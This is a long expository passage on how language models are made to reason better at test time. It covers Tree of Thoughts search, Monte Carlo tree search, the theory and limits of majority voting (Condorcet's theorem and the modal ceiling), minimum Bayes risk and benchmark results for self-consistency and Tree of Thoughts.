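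The tutorial also has a depth-first version, which explores any state that scores at least 3. In the table above, this version would explore the dead end 5, 10, 13, which scores exactly 3, and prune 4, 13, 19, which can make 24. Unlike the procedure in the paper, it takes candidates in the order the model lists them and stops at the first complete output.

### Five plans and five votes

For the Creative Writing task, Yao and colleagues drew 100 sets of four random sentences. One of the sentences is "It caught him off guard that space smelled of seared steak." For each set, the model has to write a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending with a different sentence from the set.

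The search has two rounds:

1. The model writes five independent plans. Five separate answers to a vote prompt each name the best plan, and only the plan with the most votes survives.
2. The model writes five passages from the winning plan. Another five votes choose the passage to return.

Because there is no correct passage to compare the result with, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each passage's coherence from 1 to 10 five times and averaged the ratings. Some of the researchers also compared pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced them.

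Hugging Face's tutorial shows that the votes can disagree. Two of the first four votes went to a plan that followed one narrator through all four paragraphs, and the other two went to different plans. In the first three votes, the model criticised plan 1 for having too many separate characters. In the fourth, it chose plan 1, partly because the plan told the stories of several characters. A single vote would therefore have been unreliable, which is a good reason to ask for five.

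The five plans in this run also varied less than they could have. Two opened with an instructor teaching a handstand in a gymnastics class, then moved to someone's first experience of space. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes this as a common problem with sampled branches, because random choices between tokens often change the wording but not the content. Its method has the model choose from a set of explicit actions instead.

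The vote count depends on a parser, as in self-consistency. Yao's code searches for the words "best choice is" and takes the last digit after them. If the model wrote "The best choice is 2, but 5 is close," the code would count a vote for 5.

Yao and colleagues also wrote a general version of this procedure for school mathematics and yes-or-no questions. The model writes five strategies and votes for one, then writes five solutions based on that strategy and votes for one of them.

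### Ranking and pruning crossword words

The crossword task uses 5 × 5 grids with five horizontal and five vertical clues. Yao and colleagues tested 20 puzzles and counted correct letters, correct words and solved grids. The search is depth-first because a solution can take up to ten words and a wrong word may cause trouble only later.

At each state, the program writes the known letters beside each clue and asks the model five times for possible words, with a confidence level for each. The code counts "certain" as 1, "high" as 0.5, "medium" as 0.2 and "low" as 0.1, and adds up each word's scores across the five responses. A word that appears in all five with "medium" confidence therefore ties with a word that appears once as "certain". The search tries the word with the highest total first.

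After adding a word, the program asks the model whether the other clues still have possible answers. It skips any clue with fewer than two known letters, since almost anything could still fit. If the model rates even one clue "impossible", the program prunes the state and goes back to the previous one.

For example, suppose the first two rows of a crossword are TASKS and MOTOR, and the fourth row begins with S. The first column, whose clue is "To heap", must then fit the pattern T M _ S _. The model rates this as "impossible", so the search removes the last word and tries another.

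The model can also reject a correct word that it does not recognise. Yao and colleagues give the example of "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", which GPT-4 took for a misspelling of "agenda".

Later words cannot change letters already in the grid, so backtracking is the only way to correct a mistake. After at most 100 steps, the program returns the state with the most words in place, or the first such state if there are several. This may not be the most accurate grid the search found.

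### Where the votes are counted

In self-consistency, the program counts the votes once, after all the reasoning is complete. In ToT's Creative Writing procedure, the model reads the candidate plans and votes for one, writes candidate passages based on that plan, and then reads those passages and votes again.

Tree of Thoughts can pose the choice of which state to explore as a multiple-choice question, sample the model's answer repeatedly, and count each answer as a vote. Yao and colleagues compare this to a "step-wise" form of self-consistency.

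The options are numbered, so the program can count votes without deciding whether two plans are the same. Self-consistency can't choose among essays because it depends on that comparison, whereas five answers to a vote prompt can all name the same essay.

A self-consistency vote fails when too many chains reach the same wrong answer, whereas a vote in ToT can fail because the model doesn't recognise a good plan among the candidates. An early ToT vote for a weak plan also limits every passage that follows, while one bad chain in self-consistency adds only one wrong vote.

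The searches for Game of 24 and the crosswords add up repeated ratings or confidence levels instead of using a vote between states. Like voting, this reduces the effect of one odd answer. Yao and colleagues describe a single chain of reasoning and self-consistency as special cases of ToT, with trees of limited depth and breadth.

### Long's system with a separate checker

Long (2023), in *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought*, independently developed a system with almost the same name. It also builds a tree of partial solutions, but the language model only proposes the next step. A separate checker program tests whether the step is valid. A controller program controls whether the search continues or backtracks, and a memory stores earlier states so that the search can return to them.

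Long tested the system on 30 small Sudoku-like puzzles, ten each in 3 × 3, 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 grids. Every row and column had to contain each number once. GPT-3.5-turbo filled in some cells, and the checker tested the result against the rules. The controller went back a step if the grid broke a rule or if the search had already tried more than five continuations from the same state. The system solved 27 of the 30 puzzles within the 100-round limit.

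*Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (2024) identifies the evaluator as the main difference between the two systems. Long uses a programmed or trained checker, while Yao and colleagues use the language model itself. A programmed checker always correctly detects whether a grid breaks the rules, but each kind of problem needs its own checker, and one that judges the coherence of a plan would be hard to write.

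Even a checker that catches every broken rule can miss a dead end. Suppose a row in a 3 × 3 grid contains 1, 2 and an empty cell, and the empty cell's column already contains a 3. No rule is broken yet, but no number can go in that cell. Long suspects that missing such dead ends made the search less efficient, and suggests training a neural network to control the backtracking. The paper describes how to train this network but does not test it.

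### Monte Carlo tree search

Yao and colleagues left more advanced search algorithms for later work, and many researchers have since turned to Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). According to *Forest-of-Thought* (2024), MCTS first appeared in programs that played Go in 2006. It estimates how good a state is by continuing from it and recording the results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes four phases, which the search repeats many times:

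1. Selection: start from the original problem and follow the most promising branches to a state at the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: generate new reasoning steps from that state.
3. Simulation: complete the solution and evaluate the result.
4. Backpropagation: use the result to update the estimated value of every state on the path.

The selection rule has to balance branches that have done well against branches the search has hardly tried. *No Train Still Gain* (2023), an early use of MCTS for mathematical reasoning, chooses the step with the highest value of Q + C√(ln N ÷ n). Q is the step's estimated value, N is the number of visits to the current state, n is the number of times the search has taken this step, and C sets the weight of exploration.

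Suppose the search has visited a state ten times and C is 1. It has taken step A eight times, with an average result of 0.6, and step B twice, with an average of 0.5. The formula gives 1.14 for A and 1.57 for B, so the search tries B next, even though A has the better average. B's bonus shrinks each time the search tries it, so if its results stay poor, the search returns to A.

This rule lets MCTS return to a branch that looked poor at first, whereas ToT's breadth-first search discards such a branch permanently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives a version that multiplies the exploration bonus by the language model's probability for each step, so that the search tries more probable steps first.

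The size of a step also matters. *No Train Still Gain* treats each sentence as a step because its problems usually take 3 to 10 sentences to solve, and a tree with a level for every word would require far too much computation.

MCTS can still be very expensive, because each simulation may require the model to write the rest of a solution. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), the tree for a single mathematics problem took up to half an hour and 20 million tokens, which cost about $100. The search also backtracked too often, even from states with the highest possible value. The researchers blamed the exploration bonus, but the cost kept them from testing other settings in detail. They then tried a cheaper best-first search.

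## What theory says about voting and scoring rules

Self-consistency and Tree of Thoughts both repeat a judgment and add up the results, in the hope that the right one comes up more often than any wrong one. The oldest theory of when this works is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that the voters decide independently and that each has the same probability p of being right. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that if p is above one half, the group's accuracy increases with its size and approaches 100%. If p is below one half, accuracy decreases as the group grows and approaches zero.

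For a language model, the voters are samples and p is the chance that one sample answers a particular question correctly. With five samples, the majority is right if three, four or five are right. If p is 0.6, the probability of this is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵, or 0.683.

| Votes | Accuracy if p = 0.6 | Accuracy if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
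| 5 | 0.683 | 0.317 |
| 25 | 0.846 | 0.154 |

The proof in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) adds two voters at a time, which keeps the total odd and avoids ties. Two new votes can change the result only if the old majority led by one vote and both new votes go against it. When the old margin is one vote, the new votes turn a wrong decision into a right one with probability p², and a right decision into a wrong one with probability (1 − p)².

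Together, these cases give a change in accuracy from n votes to n + 2 of C × [p(1 − p)]^((n+1)/2) × (2p − 1), where C is the number of ways n votes can give one particular answer a majority of one. Only the last factor can be negative, so each added pair of votes raises accuracy when p is above one half and lowers it when p is below. From one vote to three, with p at 0.6, the change is 1 × 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, as in the table.

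Accuracy improves slowly with more votes when p is close to one half. By a normal approximation, a majority vote needs about 130 votes to reach 99% accuracy if p is 0.6, and about 13,500 if p is 0.51. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a simple lower bound on accuracy of 1 − e^(−2n(p − 1/2)²). The bound is cautious, since it requires 231 votes to guarantee 99% accuracy when p is 0.6.

### The modal ceiling

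When a question has many possible answers, the correct one doesn't need half the votes to win. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. Condorcet's condition fails because 30% is less than half. But the correct answer is three times as common as any other, so a plurality vote will select it with enough samples. In one set of samples that Bay and Yearick analysed, such questions accounted for more than half of the vote's accuracy.

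More generally, the vote converges to the modal answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The proof takes four steps:

1. Call the modal answer's probability p₁ and the runner-up's probability p₂. The margin is p₁ − p₂.
2. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability. This is the law of large numbers.
3. After enough samples, every share differs from its probability by less than half the margin.
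4. The modal answer's share is then above the midpoint between p₁ and p₂, and every other share is below it. The modal answer therefore wins.

In the earlier example of Henry's bicycle trip, the correct answer, 25, had a total probability of 45% and the wrong answer 40 had 30%. The midpoint is 37.5%, so 25 is certain to win if its share of the samples is above that level and every other answer's share is below it. If two answers tie for the highest probability, there is no margin, and *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives each a 50% chance of leading the other, however many samples the model produces.

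On a single question, the vote's accuracy therefore approaches 1 if the modal answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Over a whole benchmark, it approaches the share of questions whose modal answer is correct. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved this limit in *Inference Scaling Laws*, and Bay and Yearick later named it the modal ceiling. If the modal answer is correct on 70 out of 100 questions, a plurality vote with unlimited samples scores 70%.

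Coverage has no such limit on questions that the model can sometimes answer. When the modal answer is wrong, extra samples can therefore raise coverage while making the vote less likely to return the correct answer. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) calls voting a "mode amplifier" for this reason. It concludes that agreement between samples can show what a model usually answers, but measuring its accuracy requires questions with known answers.

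### What can move the ceiling

The modal ceiling depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. PaLM-540B's greedy chain for Henry's question ended in 40, so at a temperature near zero almost every vote would go to 40. A higher temperature spreads the samples over more chains, and the correct answer can then overtake 40 if many different chains lead to it.

*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) reports this pattern in experiments. At higher temperatures, single samples were less accurate, but the vote levelled off at a higher accuracy as more samples were added. This final accuracy was often highest near a temperature of 1. With few samples, a lower temperature worked better, because more varied answers take more votes to settle.

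More varied samples don't always help a vote. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that best-of-n can benefit from any chance of a correct answer, while a vote benefits only if the correct answer becomes the most common one. For example, a prompt that raises the correct answer's share of samples from 0% to 10% helps best-of-n with a good verifier, but not a vote in which a wrong answer still has 30%.

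Labelled examples can help choose better voters. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, made 1,000 versions of a model by adding fixed random amounts to its token scores. They kept the 50 versions that did best on a small set of labelled examples, then took a vote among their greedy answers. With the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, this vote scored 81.3%, compared with 77.7% for an ordinary vote over samples. Chance could explain some of this small gap. Choosing the voters mattered more on weaker models, because it removed unreliable ones.

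A reward model, a verifier trained to score solutions, can also change the ceiling on voting's accuracy. Wu and colleagues prove that if votes are weighted by reward, the winner converges to the answer with the highest total of probability times reward. If 14 has a 40% probability and the correct answer, 18, has 20%, the reward model must score chains ending in 18 more than twice as highly, on average, as those ending in 14 for 18 to win. Wu and colleagues argue informally that any reward model better than random raises the ceiling, but one that is right on average can still favour a wrong answer on a particular question.

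### How the margin sets the speed

Voting needs fewer samples to find the modal answer when the margin is wide. Wu and colleagues show that the probability of the vote missing the modal answer is at most A × e^(−nδ²/2), where A is the number of possible answers, n the number of samples and δ the margin. This bound falls exponentially as n grows, but because δ is squared, halving the margin quadruples the number of samples needed for the same bound.

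*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) gives a simpler estimate: about 4 ÷ δ² samples are enough to identify the modal answer with 95% confidence. The following figures apply this formula:

- 16 samples for a margin of 50 points
- 100 samples for a margin of 20 points
- 178 samples for the margin of 15 points in Henry's question
- 1,600 samples for a margin of 5 points.

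Fewer samples often work, but less reliably. With the 40 samples that Wang and colleagues used, the vote has about an 87% chance of returning 25 for Henry's question, according to a normal approximation that assumes no other answer is nearly as common as the answers 25 and 40.

Bay and Yearick instead expect the vote to stabilise after roughly as many samples as the "effective number of answers", which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities. This number is low when a few answers take most of the probability, so it can be far too low an estimate in a close contest. If two answers have probabilities of 50% and 49%, the effective number of answers is about two, but the 4 ÷ δ² estimate is 40,000 samples.

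Best-of-n with a reliable verifier needs far fewer samples than voting, because the correct answer only has to appear once. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the correct answer is the most likely one, the samples needed grow in proportion to 1 ÷ δ² for self-consistency and 1 ÷ δ for best-of-n. If the margin δ shrinks to a tenth of its size, voting needs about 100 times as many samples and best-of-n about ten times as many. For Henry's question, eight samples have a 99% chance of including the correct answer, 25.

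The comparison assumes a verifier that always scores the correct answer highest. The proof therefore supports using such a verifier where one exists, but it doesn't apply to an ordinary reward model that sometimes scores a wrong answer highest.

Margins also determine how best to divide a fixed number of samples among many questions. Li and Long show that most samples should go to questions where the correct answer has a small lead. Questions where the lead is large need few samples, and more samples can't correct the vote on a question whose modal answer is wrong. The exact rule requires knowing each question's margin and correct answer, so in practice a system can only approximate it.

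### Why more votes can lower a benchmark score

A benchmark usually contains some questions where the model's most likely answer is correct and others where it is wrong. More votes raise accuracy on the first group and lower it on the second, and these changes can happen at different rates. The table shows a benchmark of two-answer questions in which the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 40% chance on the other half.

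| Votes | Questions with p = 0.9 | Questions with p = 0.4 | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.352 | 0.662 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.317 | 0.654 |
| 25 | more than 0.999 | 0.154 | 0.577 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

Overall accuracy peaks at three votes. Going from one vote to three raises accuracy by 7.2 points on the easy questions and lowers it by 4.8 on the hard ones. Going from three to five adds only 1.9 points on the easy questions and lowers accuracy by 3.5 on the hard ones. Beyond five votes, accuracy on the easy questions can barely rise because nearly all the answers are already correct, but accuracy on the hard ones continues to fall.

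Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, derived a formula for the best number of votes on a benchmark of this kind. If α is the share of easy questions, p₁ the accuracy on them and p₂ the accuracy on the hard ones, the best number is

2 × log[α(2p₁ − 1) ÷ ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] ÷ log[p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ (p₁(1 − p₁))].

For the benchmark in the table, this gives 2.8, which rounds to three. The formula applies only when accuracy rises and then falls.

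Accuracy can also fall first and then rise. If the model has a 60% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 10% chance on the other half, accuracy starts at 0.350, drops to 0.338 with three votes, then rises to 0.423 with 25 and approaches 0.5. Voting quickly removes the little accuracy the model has on the hard questions, while slowly improving its accuracy on the easy ones. Someone who tested only one and three votes would wrongly conclude that voting doesn't help.

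Chen and colleagues found both patterns with GPT-3.5-Turbo on multiple-choice questions. In one test, the model had to decide whether the evidence about each of 500 claims supported it, refuted it, was conflicting, or was insufficient. Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of votes increased from 2 to 1,000. On one hard claim, the model gave the correct answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so a large vote almost always returned that wrong answer.

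In slides on the same work, Chen and colleagues classify 53% of a set of high school physics questions as easy and 47% as difficult, according to whether more votes helped. With more votes, accuracy rose on the easy questions and fell on the difficult ones, as expected from the theory. The model is old, and fewer of these questions would probably be difficult for a stronger model, but the same effect would appear on any benchmark where the stronger model's most common answer is often wrong.

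Chen and colleagues also tested a version in which the model removes answers it judges wrong before the vote. This changes which answer is most common, but the result still converges to the most common remaining answer. On the physics questions, accuracy with this filter first fell and then rose.

To find the best number of votes for a real task, a developer needs questions with known answers. Li and Long warn against using the same questions to choose a setting and to measure its accuracy, because the winning setting may have scored well partly by luck. They compared 25 settings of GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K and calculated an upper limit on the winner's error rate that should have held in at least 95% of trials. On fresh questions, the error rate exceeded the limit in 22.5% of trials.

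### Independent samples and shared errors

Condorcet's theorem can apply to repeated samples from one model, even though they come from the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Once the question and settings are fixed, each sample is a separate random draw that doesn't affect the next. Bay and Yearick checked this by comparing five separate sampling runs on the same questions. The model's success rate on each question hardly changed between runs, and the estimated correlation was 0.0007.

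Samples that are independent on each question appear correlated when results from many questions are pooled. A wrong first sample suggests that the question is hard, which makes a wrong second sample more likely. On the mixed benchmark above, average accuracy is 65%. If every sample had a 65% chance of being right on every question, 25 votes would score 94%. They score only 57.7% because the condition that p must be above one half fails on the hard questions, which make up half of the benchmark.

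Using different models can help if their errors differ. Suppose model A answers Henry's question with 40 half the time and with 25 in 30% of cases, while model B answers 35 half the time and 25 in 40% of cases. Each model's most common answer is wrong. In a vote with equal numbers of samples from both, the correct answer, 25, wins with about 35% of the votes, while 40 and 35 get about 25% each, as long as neither model often repeats the other's mistake. If model B had also favoured 40, the combined vote would still have been wrong.

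Models often share mistakes. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine models acting as judges, whose errors had an average correlation of about 0.39. They estimate the number of effective votes as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation. For nine judges, this gives about two. Some of the correlation may come from questions that are hard for every model, and the figure doesn't separate this effect from shared mistakes.

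Models with different accuracies should also have different weights. For a model with accuracy x on questions with K options, *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) derives the best weight as log[(K − 1)x ÷ (1 − x)]. With four options, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 3.3 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 1.5. The better model can therefore outvote two of the weaker ones, but not three. A model that guesses at random is right 25% of the time and gets a weight of zero.

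If all the voters are equally accurate, these weights are equal, and the ordinary vote is the best rule. Ai and colleagues apply this result to repeated samples from one model. However, the proof assumes that the voters' errors are independent given the correct answer alone, without also knowing how hard the question is. Repeated samples don't meet this condition because they all answer the same hard questions, so the result doesn't mean that a vote over one model's samples can exceed the modal ceiling.

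### Matching the rule to the score

A plurality vote is a good rule when an answer is either right or wrong. For many tasks, though, some wrong answers are better than others. If a reader would rate a book 8 out of 10, predicting 7 is better than predicting 3.

Suppose a model predicts the reader's rating five times and produces 3, 3, 7, 8 and 9. The mode is 3, the median is 7 and the mean is 6. The table shows how well each would do on average if the reader's rating were equally likely to match any of the five samples.

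| Prediction | Chance of an exact match | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (mode) | 40% | 3.0 | 15.4 |
| 7 (median) | 20% | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| 6 (mean) | 0% | 2.4 | 6.4 |

Each prediction is best for one kind of score. The mode is best for exact matches because it agrees with the most samples. The median is best for absolute error, which is the distance between the prediction and the true value. Moving the prediction from 7 to 7.5 would increase the total error, because it would be half a point closer to two samples but half a point further from the other three. Moving it down would also increase the total error.

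Squared error penalises large mistakes much more heavily, since a mistake of 6 points counts as 36 and a mistake of 1 point as 1. The best prediction is always the mean, where the total distance to the samples above it equals the total distance to the samples below it. At 6, the three higher samples are 1, 2 and 3 points away and the two lower ones are 3 points away each, so both sides add up to 6.

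Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, turned this argument into a method for numerical predictions. They sample several outputs, then take the mean or median, depending on how error is measured. In one of their examples, a model predicting a product rating from a review gives one star a probability of 30%, three stars 30% and five stars 40%. Choosing the median, three stars, gives an expected absolute error of 1.4 stars, compared with 1.8 for the mode, five stars.

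The argument relies on the model's samples resembling the real uncertainty about the answer. If the model's ratings are almost always too high, their mean and median will be too high as well. *TRACT* (2025) notes that taking the mean can still give large errors, because standard training treats a number as text and doesn't reward the model for coming close. The choice between the rules also matters less when nearly all the samples are the same, and Lukasik and colleagues found smaller gains with larger models.

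Averaging would make no sense for most of the mathematical questions in earlier sections. If half of the chains for Henry's question end in 25 and half in 40, the mean is 32.5, which is wrong and is not the answer any chain gave.

### Choosing among texts

These rules are all cases of minimum Bayes risk, the principle of returning the output with the lowest expected error. In practice, a program compares each candidate with each of the m samples and returns the candidate with the highest average score, argmax_y (1/m) Σ G(y_i, y). G measures how well candidate y would do if sample y_i were the correct output.

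Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, show that self-consistency is the special case in which G is 1 if two final answers are the same and 0 otherwise. They also use the principle to explain why voting worked better over samples than over beam-search outputs in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Their explanation is that samples give a fair estimate of the expected score, whereas beam search returns only the most probable texts.

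For free text, G can be a measure of similarity. Suppose that a model writes four different summaries of an article, with these similarities on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| B | 0.8 | – | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | – | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | – | 0.4 |

A plurality vote would end in a four-way tie because no two summaries are identical. Minimum Bayes risk returns summary A, which is the most similar to the others. With 40 summaries, the program would compare 780 pairs, which is fast if the measure counts shared words but can be slow if it needs another model.

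The most typical text isn't always the best. This rule would reject summary D even if D were the only one to mention the article's main finding. A vote prompt in Tree of Thoughts could select D if the model identified it as the best summary.

Bertsch and colleagues recommend choosing outputs with the same measure used to evaluate them, since this usually gives the largest improvement on that measure. However, any faults in the measure then affect which output is chosen. They cite studies of machine translation in which one measure favoured short sentences and another led to more errors in names and numbers. In a further study, people did not prefer the settings with the highest automatic score.

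### How pruning errors add up in a tree

Tree of Thoughts prunes at every level, so a search that can't backtrack can fail at any level by discarding every state that leads to a solution.

If a correct state has a 90% chance of surviving each round of pruning, it has a 73% chance (0.9³) of surviving three rounds and a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten. To have a 90% chance of surviving all ten, it would need about a 99% chance in each round.

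Game of 24 has only three rounds, which limits the damage from bad pruning. Yao and colleagues' search solved 74% of the puzzles. If bad pruning had caused all the failures, a correct path would have survived each round about 90% of the time. The model may also have failed to propose a useful step or made an error in the final equation, so the evaluations may have been better than that.

A single chain has a similar problem, because each of its steps can go wrong. Suppose the search always has at least one correct step among its candidates and keeps a correct state 90% of the time at each step. If the model on its own takes a correct step 80% of the time, a ten-step chain succeeds 11% of the time and the search 35%. If the model takes a correct step 95% of the time, the chain succeeds 60% of the time, more often than the search. In this simple case, the search helps only if the model is better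 at keeping correct states than at taking correct steps.

Having several correct states makes pruning safer. If two correct states each survive with probability 0.9, and the errors are independent, at least one survives with probability 0.99. If the search begins every round with two correct states, it keeps at least one through ten rounds about 90% of the time. A wider search can help in this way, but the benefit is smaller if the model scores both states too low for the same reason.

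Repeating an evaluation has the same limits as repeating an answer. If the model prefers the better of two plans 60% of the time, taking the majority of five votes raises this to 68%, but if it prefers the better plan only 40% of the time, the same vote lowers this to 32%. Repetition reduces random variation, but makes a consistent mistake more likely to decide the result.

Wu and colleagues describe a less abrupt alternative to pruning called REBASE, which uses a softmax over reward model scores to divide the next round's continuations among the states. Their experiments used a softmax temperature of 0.1. At that temperature, three states with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 would get shares of about 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. With 16 continuations, the first state would get about 14, the second two and the third none, so a low score can still end a branch.

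### Why a vote cannot reveal a dead end

In the puzzle (4, 9, 10, 13), the states (5, 10, 13), (1, 4, 13) and (10, 13, 13) are all dead ends. If a vote prompt contained only these three, the model would still have to pick one as the most promising. It might choose (5, 10, 13) five times out of five, and the vote count would be the same as if that state were excellent.

The vote count only shows how the candidates compare with each other, not how good they are. A perfect judge chooses the first of two plans whether they deserve 9 and 8 out of 10 or 2 and 1. More votes don't help, because even a unanimous result is compatible with both cases.

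With a value prompt, the model can rate all three states "impossible", and the program can then go back to an earlier state or stop and report that it found no solution. Ratings also let the program compare states that never appeared in the same prompt, which it must do to decide whether to continue on one branch or return to another.

But the search has to use this information, and the breadth-first search for Game of 24 doesn't, because it keeps five states however low their ratings are. REBASE also discards the overall level of the scores, because a softmax depends only on the differences between them. Two states with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 get the same shares as two with scores of 0.3 and 0.1.

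A vote prompt could include "none of these" as an option. The model would then have to judge whether any candidate is good enough, as it does with a value prompt.

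## Benchmark gains over a single chain of thought

The first experiments on self-consistency and Tree of Thoughts found large gains over a single chain of thought on at least some tasks. Later experiments on stronger models have often found smaller gains, mainly because a single chain from a stronger model is already right more often.

### Self-consistency on the models of 2022

Wang and colleagues tested self-consistency on four families of language model: UL2, LaMDA, PaLM and GPT-3. For every question, they compared one greedy chain with a vote over 40 chains sampled from the same prompt. They ran each vote ten times and averaged the results. On the arithmetic tests, the standard deviation across runs was at most 0.5 points.

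The table gives some of the results as percentages, first for the greedy chain and then for the vote. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge and several steps of reasoning. In the last-letter task, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so "Elon Musk" becomes "nk".

| Model | GSM8K | AQuA | StrategyQA | Last letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1 → 7.3 | 23.6 → 26.9 | 53.3 → 54.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
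| LaMDA-137B | 17.1 → 27.7 | 17.7 → 26.8 | 65.4 → 67.8 | 8.2 → 8.2 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 14.6 → 23.4 | 18.9 → 25.6 | 56.7 → 61.7 | 7.8 → 10.0 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 → 78.0 | 39.8 → 52.0 | 73.4 → 79.8 | 70.4 → 73.4 |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5 → 74.4 | 35.8 → 48.3 | 75.3 → 81.6 | 65.8 → 70.8 |

On GSM8K, the stronger models gained most. PaLM gained less on arithmetic tests where it already scored above 90%. Its accuracy rose from 94.7% to 99.3% on MultiArith and from 91.9% to 93.7% on AddSub.

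UL2 solved none of the last-letter problems with either method. The test problems had four words, which made them harder than the two-word worked examples. UL2 also gained only 0.1 points, from 50.4% to 50.5%, on a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after several flips. Guessing would score about 50%, so the chains probably contained almost no useful information that voting could use.

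Voting also helped on some tasks where a single chain of thought did harm. In natural language inference, the model reads two passages and decides whether the second follows from the first. PaLM-540B scored as follows on three tests of this kind:

| Method | ANLI (round 1) | e-SNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no reasoning | 69.1 | 85.8 | 84.8 |
| One greedy chain | 68.8 | 81.0 | 79.1 |
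| Vote over sampled chains | 78.5 | 88.4 | 86.3 |

On RTE, writing out the reasoning cost PaLM 5.7 points, and the vote recovered this loss and added 1.5 points.

Voting improved accuracy even without a carefully written prompt. When Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the worked examples' reasoning with random ones, LaMDA's single-chain accuracy on GSM8K fell from 17.1% to 14.9%. Voting with the faulty prompt scored 23.4%, better than a single chain with the correct prompt. Voting also raised PaLM's accuracy from 43.0% to 69.2% when the prompt included an instruction to reason step by step but no worked examples. The gain was much smaller, from 5.0% to 6.5%, when LaMDA wrote only equations. Wang and colleagues suggest that such short chains leave less room for variety.

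These experiments show that a vote over 40 chains is more accurate than one chain. They can't show whether voting is a good use of the extra computation, because the vote had 40 times as many outputs as the baseline. That would require comparing methods that use the same amount of computation. Using a greedy chain as the baseline probably didn't exaggerate the gains, at least for UL2, whose greedy chain was more accurate on AQuA than a single sampled chain.

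### Tree of Thoughts on GPT-4

Yao and colleagues ran their main experiments with GPT-4 in May 2023. For the single-chain baselines, they averaged results over 100 samples per puzzle in Game of 24 and ten per task in crosswords and Creative Writing. The self-consistency baseline in Game of 24 was a vote over 100 chains.

| Task and measure | Direct answer | One chain | Self-consistency | ToT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
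| Game of 24, puzzles solved | 7.3% | 4.0% | 9.0% | 74% |
| Crosswords, correct letters | 38.7% | 40.6% | – | 78% |
| Crosswords, correct words | 14% | 15.6% | – | 60% |
| Crosswords, grids solved | 0% | 1% | – | 20% |
| Creative Writing, GPT-4's score out of 10 | 6.19 | 6.93 | – | 7.56 |
| GSM8K, correct answers | 51% | 86% | – | 90% |
| StrategyQA, correct answers | 73% | 82% | – | 83% |

Tree of Thoughts' gain in Game of 24 is far too large to be due to chance. Self-consistency is poorly suited to this puzzle because several different equations can be correct and split the vote. But even a perfect verifier choosing among 100 chains of thought for each puzzle would have solved only 49% of the puzzles.

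The crossword result is less precise. ToT solved 4 of 20 grids, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 6% to 44%. The percentage of correct words rose from 15.6% to 60%, which is stronger evidence that the search helped, although words in the same grid share letters, so they are not independent results.

In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of Creative Writing passages, the researchers preferred ToT in 41 pairs and the single chain in 21, and found the other 38 similarly coherent. If they had no preference between the methods, a split at least as uneven as 41 to 21 would occur less than 2% of the time. But the researchers had designed ToT and might have recognised its style.

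GPT-4's scores have a different weakness, because the same model also wrote the passages and voted on them. Any bias in how it rates coherence could therefore have helped ToT. A simpler method, in which GPT-4 wrote a passage directly and then revised it up to five times, scored about the same, averaging 7.67 to ToT's 7.56. Revising the ToT passages raised their average to 7.91.

Yao and colleagues chose their three main tasks to challenge GPT-4, so the results don't show how much ToT would help with more ordinary questions. Their additional tests on 100 questions each from GSM8K and StrategyQA are more informative. ToT answered four more questions correctly than a single chain of thought on GSM8K and one more on StrategyQA, differences that could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement over a direct answer came from the chain of thought itself, which raised GSM8K accuracy from 51%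 to 86%. Yao and colleagues think StrategyQA mainly tests knowledge, which a search over reasoning steps can't supply.

Tree of Thoughts (ToT) also helped the weaker GPT-3.5, raising its success rate in Game of 24 from 3% to 19% and its Creative Writing score from 5.16 to 6.62. As with self-consistency, a weak model could gain little on a task where it seldom produced the right steps.

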